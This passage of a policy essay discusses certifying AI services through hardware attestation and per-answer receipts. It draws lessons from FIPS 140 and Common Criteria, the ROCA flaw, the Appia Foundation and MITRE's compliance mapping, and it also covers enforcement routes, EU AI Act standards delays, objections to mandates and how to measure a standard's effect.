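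NIST had also tried issuing interim certificates after less rigorous reviews. These last two years instead of five (atsec, *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*). This is a reasonable emergency measure if the certificate clearly lists what the reviewers skipped. Before retiring an old edition of the standard, a committee should also check how many renewals its reviewers can handle. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date when vendors could no longer use remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to support new federal sales (Gervis, 2025, *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*).

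AI services couldn't wait that long. A provider that releases new serving software every week would have issued 53 more versions while Amazon's module was on the list. It would be better to reserve the slow, expensive evaluation for the chip and the small program that writes receipts, and to run automated tests on each weekly release. NIST is working with laboratories and vendors to automate parts of its own validation, as atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes.

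### Certificates that outlive the product

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and both start changing soon after certification. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched 5,356 current and archived Common Criteria certificates with the US database of known vulnerabilities. They found vulnerabilities in 362 products, which is probably an underestimate because many products have no matching entry in the database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, so a search could in principle have found them. However, some of the matches are wrong, and some flaws may lie outside the part of the product that the laboratory examined.

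Certified products can also go without updates while attackers learn more about them. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* reports that 324 of 415 recently validated modules, or 78%, had no public update recorded after validation. Some may not have needed one. But Peter Hesse, commenting on the post, blames the rules, because changing the code puts vendors back in the queue and so gives them an incentive to leave bugs unfixed.

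NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) confirms that a patched module is no longer the validated one, but strongly recommends patching anyway. The vendor should then have a laboratory test the new version and use NIST's faster route for security fixes. This advice is sensible, but a buyer whose contract permits only validated modules cannot install the patch until the new version is validated. An AI standard could avoid this conflict with a third status, "patched, retest pending", which buyers would accept for, say, 90 days.

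Attestation gives an AI standard an advantage over older schemes because it can show customers, as well as administrators, whether a server is still in its certified configuration. Patel describes administrators who follow a vendor's manual but never reach the certified configuration, or who later leave it by changing one setting. Patel recommends a command that tells them whether the device is still in the certified state.

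### The register, incidents and withdrawal

A 2017 flaw called ROCA shows why a register should list components. Estonia's national identity cards used a faulty library for generating keys, supplied by the chip maker Infineon. An incident notice from June 2017, described by Janovsky and colleagues, named two affected products from a different company. Estonia's government didn't realise that its cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online.

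The researchers later tried to trace the flaw through references between certificates. They found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library. A register for AI should therefore list the hash of each library, driver and firmware version in a certified service. If someone finds a flaw in one of them, the certifier can search for its hash and warn every affected customer the same day.

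The register should also list products still under review. NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives each module's status and the date it reached that status, which helps a buyer see whether the vendor, the laboratory or NIST has to act next.

Certifiers can't count on vendors to withdraw their own certificates. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability. They suspect that vendors usually end certificates early for other reasons. The standard should let the certifier suspend a certificate on credible evidence, then hear from the provider before deciding whether to withdraw it. It could require providers to report a suspected forgery or an unapproved model within 24 hours, and to tell customers within three days. These limits are suggestions, but without one, a provider could investigate for months while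 the hospital kept using the service.

### Appia: from requirements to reusable evidence

Most AI services combine the work of several companies. The Appia Foundation wants to avoid the waste of having the whole chain examined again for each customer. According to the Linux Foundation, Appia's 13 initial members include Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, the testing company Nemko and the insurance firm Armilla.

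Appia plans two layers of specifications. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer covers what an organisation has to do, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer covers how somebody checks it. Many governance documents include only the requirements. For the hospital's claim, a requirement might be that only the tested release answers questions. The matching assessment text would specify the receipts, the sample size and the result that counts as a failure.

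Nemko Digital (2026) lists three questions that the specifications should answer: what is being examined, who is responsible for which part, and what "good" means in terms specific enough to test. These are the right questions, but the specifications will also need to cover who might cheat and when a result stops being valid. Nemko's page gave August 2026 as the planned date for the detailed specifications.

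Appia may never issue a certificate, because its FAQ leaves the steering committee to decide whether the foundation will develop or own certification schemes. The FAQ also states that conformity is a technical result and doesn't mean an organisation has obeyed the law. Appia's members include companies that will be assessed and companies that sell assessments, but no hospital or patients' group. Appia plans an advisory board with members from academia, government and civil society, and it would help if the board had powers beyond giving advice.

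#### Four companies and one chatbot

Suppose a chip maker sells processors to a cloud company, a developer runs its model in that cloud, and an application builder turns the model into a chatbot for hospitals. The builder adds a system prompt and a drug database. Under Appia's "evidence pass-through", each company could rely on what the companies before it have already shown:

| Company | Evidence it can pass on | What ends that evidence | What somebody still has to show |
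|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | An evaluation of the TEE design; signed firmware measurements | A new attack on the design; expiry | This server has a listed chip and current firmware |
| Cloud company | An inspection of the site; a list of its chips | Moved servers; a failed inspection | The attested server handles this customer's questions |
| Model developer | The release manifest; a laboratory's test of that release | A new release; a withdrawn report | The builder's prompt and database don't spoil the result |
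| Application builder | A test of the finished chatbot on nurses' questions | A change to the model, prompt or database | Nurses use it only for the purposes tested |

Attestation and receipts can't be passed on in this way, because the hospital needs a new attestation result every day and a new receipt for every answer.

The application builder can't rely on the developer's test result alone. If the laboratory tested the model by itself, its report doesn't cover a model that reads from a drug database, even though the weights are identical. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists details that evaluators of frontier models should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use and the methods used to draw out its abilities. With that information, the builder can see which parts of the test to repeat.

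The combined certificate should expire when the first of its components does. If the chip's evaluation lasts until 2030, the site inspection until December 2027 and the model test until 7 June 2027, the certificate ends on 7 June 2027. It should also state the lowest attacker level that any component was assessed against. A chip evaluated against visitors with physical access doesn't help much if the cloud company has only protected its site against remote intruders.

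If a laboratory test costs $300,000 and 50 builders use the same model, reusing one test's results saves them up to $14.7 million. But if the laboratory made a mistake, it affects all 50 products, much as Infineon's mistake affected Estonia's cards. Contracts should therefore require each company to notify the next one when its evidence changes or expires, and the register should record who relies on what.

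### How much of an existing rulebook attestation can cover

Many organisations already have to follow security rules, and attestation could supply some of the evidence that they do. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), an annex to its framework for continuous attestation, examines several sets of rules. One is NIST SP 800-171, whose 110 controls US defence contractors have to follow when they handle certain sensitive information. MITRE says that attestation provides relevant technical evidence for about 21 of these controls (19%), but its table lists only 13 (12%).

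The 13 include keeping a baseline configuration, encrypting data in transit, detecting malicious code and retaining audit records. Most concern a machine's state, which a machine can report. MITRE excludes staff training, background checks, incident plans, physical security, penetration tests and decisions about acceptable risk.

Even some of the 13 controls probably need other evidence too. One concerns physical and logical restrictions on who can change a system. MITRE's evidence for it is that the TEE isolates memory and that customers can't alter the platform's reference values. Neither fact is evidence of physical restrictions, such as a locked server room, and MITRE's introduction excludes physical security from the mapping.

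At least four-fifths of these controls still depend on people and paperwork, so a provider that sold attestation as "automatic compliance" would badly mislead its customers. The rest still matter, because controls aren't equally valuable and a machine can check these every minute, while an assessor visits only occasionally. MITRE proposes signed statements for individual controls, with each statement expiring after about one reporting interval.

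The same document maps attestation to eight technical provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health records in the US. A hospital still has to decide which safeguards are reasonable for its situation.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A provider can ignore a voluntary standard until somebody makes ignoring it expensive.

| Route | What a provider loses by failing | Main weakness |
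|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing rules | Government sales | Governments may keep requiring an outdated edition |
| Private contracts | The customer, or damages | Small customers can't negotiate |
| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | Insurers have little history of AI losses |
| Export licences | Permission to ship or receive chips | Political priorities can override the evidence |
| EU presumption of conformity | An easier way to show compliance | It depends on finished and officially cited standards |

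Purchasing rules are probably the quickest of these routes for a government. The US Department of Defense began putting its contractor security scheme, CMMC, into new contracts in November 2025, and according to MITRE, contractors need outside assessments from November 2026. This made SP 800-171 a condition of sale without Congress requiring it of every company. Health-care buyers also have a precedent in the testing events NIST describes, where makers of health software connect their products before formal certification. A purchasing group for 200 hospitals could copy this process and would have much more bargaining power than one hospital.

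Contracts are more flexible. A contract could let the hospital withhold payment for any day the claim fails and leave without penalty after three such days. It should specify the edition of the standard and a procedure for adopting new ones.

Insurers want evidence they can compare across companies, which Armilla argues would help them price AI risks. But a premium discount for certification may be a weak incentive on its own. A provider that pays $100,000 a year in premiums and gets 10% off would take 20 years to recover the cost of a $200,000 certification. An insurer that refuses to cover uncertified medical chatbots would have more influence, though it would need good reasons to believe that certified ones cause fewer losses.

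Governments can use export controls to reward companies that supply evidence, as well as to penalise those that don't. In 2024 the US Commerce Department opened its Validated End User programme to data centres, so that approved sites could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A certificate for chip identity and site security could support a data centre's application to the programme. The danger is that a government grants access in exchange for something unrelated to security, so that passing the tests no longer determines who gets the chips.

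### Europe's unfinished standards and America's private tests

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though companies don't have to use any particular technical standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) treats this presumption as part of the Act's conformity assessment. The presumption applies only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, and authorities can still challenge it with evidence. A standard from Appia or NIST would therefore have to go through the European standards bodies before following it could give a company this presumption.

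The standards bodies missed the European Commission's original target of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main texts available by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, the rules would apply at the latest from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

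A provider in late 2026 therefore has to prepare without knowing which standards will give it the presumption of conformity. It can still collect evidence that is likely to be useful under any version, such as logs, test reports and records of changes. When a law depends on standards that don't exist yet, regulators have to either enforce vague requirements or wait for the standards.

In the United States, government testers can examine some models before release. OpenAI says its partnerships with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have led to concrete improvements in its systems. But the White House's voluntary framework for such tests was still unpublished in September, so a hospital can't cite it in a contract. The secrecy also affects developers, who may feel unable to refuse a voluntary test because the same government grants export licences and buys AI. If the criteria were published,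 developers would at least know what they were being asked to pass.

### The case against making it compulsory

Opponents of a mandate worry about surveillance. A government could use a system that identifies every chip and logs every answer to learn who is using AI, where and for what. Designers can reduce this risk by publishing only hashes, letting customers keep their own receipts and having machines release the results of checks instead of raw data. These measures protect what a hospital's nurses ask an AI, but they don't necessarily hide how often the hospital uses it, and a later government could demand more data. A mandate should therefore limit what anyone may collect, as well as what they may publish.

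Remote control is a harder problem. If a model's key is released only to approved machines, whoever approves the machines can stop the model by refusing, even though attestation alone doesn't let anybody switch off a chip. A law that required approval would give the approver power over every service in the country. The law could require several independent verifiers, a right of appeal and a grace period when a verifier fails. It could also prohibit any requirement for a remote off switch, though governments may well resist that condition because some of them want such a switch.

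Small firms would find a mandate much harder to afford than large ones. A $200,000 evaluation would cost a company with $1 million in annual revenue 20% of that revenue, but a company with $1 billion only 0.02%. Shared evidence and free verification software would help small firms, but would also push them towards the few large clouds that already have certificates, so certifiers would need to accept evidence from smaller hosts on the same terms.

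Anyone can run or modify an open model's published weights on a private computer, and the developer can't attest to machines it doesn't control. A law that held the developer responsible for those machines would in effect ban open releases. Responsibility should fall on whoever offers a service and makes a claim about it. A company that serves an open model to hospitals can prove which weights it uses as easily as anyone else, and customers can repeat its computations because the weights are public.

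These objections are good reasons not to require attestation of every AI service. They are much weaker against a rule that makes claims voluntary but requires anyone who makes one to have evidence for it and holds them responsible if it is false. Governments could start with that rule and require specific claims only for uses where a hidden change could seriously hurt someone, such as advice on drug doses.

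### Finding out whether the standard works

The number of certificates shows whether providers have adopted the standard, not whether it has made AI services more trustworthy. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a contractor's report published by NIST in January, found very little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals. Lane suggests starting with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how the work is supposed to lead to the result. For the served-model claim, it could look like this:

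| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, money and existing research |
| Activities | Drafting, trials and consultation |
| Outputs | The published standard and its test set |
| Outcomes | Services certified; contracts that use the claim; failed checks that led to action |
| Goals | Fewer undisclosed model changes and less harm from them |

Lane also asks what would have happened without the standard. Hospitals that require certificates may be more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison with other hospitals could overstate the standard's effect. One remedy is to compare how much each group changes over time.

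Suppose investigators secretly buy answers from chatbot services before the standard takes effect and again two years later. Among services that adopt it, the share of purchases answered by the wrong model falls from 8% to 3%. Among the others, it falls from 7% to 5%. The estimated effect is

(8 − 3) − (7 − 5) = 3 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also needs a lot of data. With 500 purchases in each group in each round, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, while with 1,000 it would just pass the usual 95% threshold.

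The investigators have to use the same test on both groups. They can't count failed receipts, because services outside the scheme don't issue receipts. Since black-box tests may miss a quantised copy, the investigators would also need to inspect a random sample of services in both groups. If more hospitals want to join the pilot than it can accept, the committee could choose among them by lottery, which would make the comparison much fairer.

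Lane recommends collecting data before the standard takes effect and having independent outsiders evaluate it. They should look for harms as well as benefits, such as whether nurses at hospitals with certified chatbots check doses less often and whether small providers have left the market. Before seeing any results, the committee should write down what would make it revise or withdraw the standard. If wrong-model answers haven't fallen after two years and nurses have become less careful, the committee should stop issuing certificates until it knows why.
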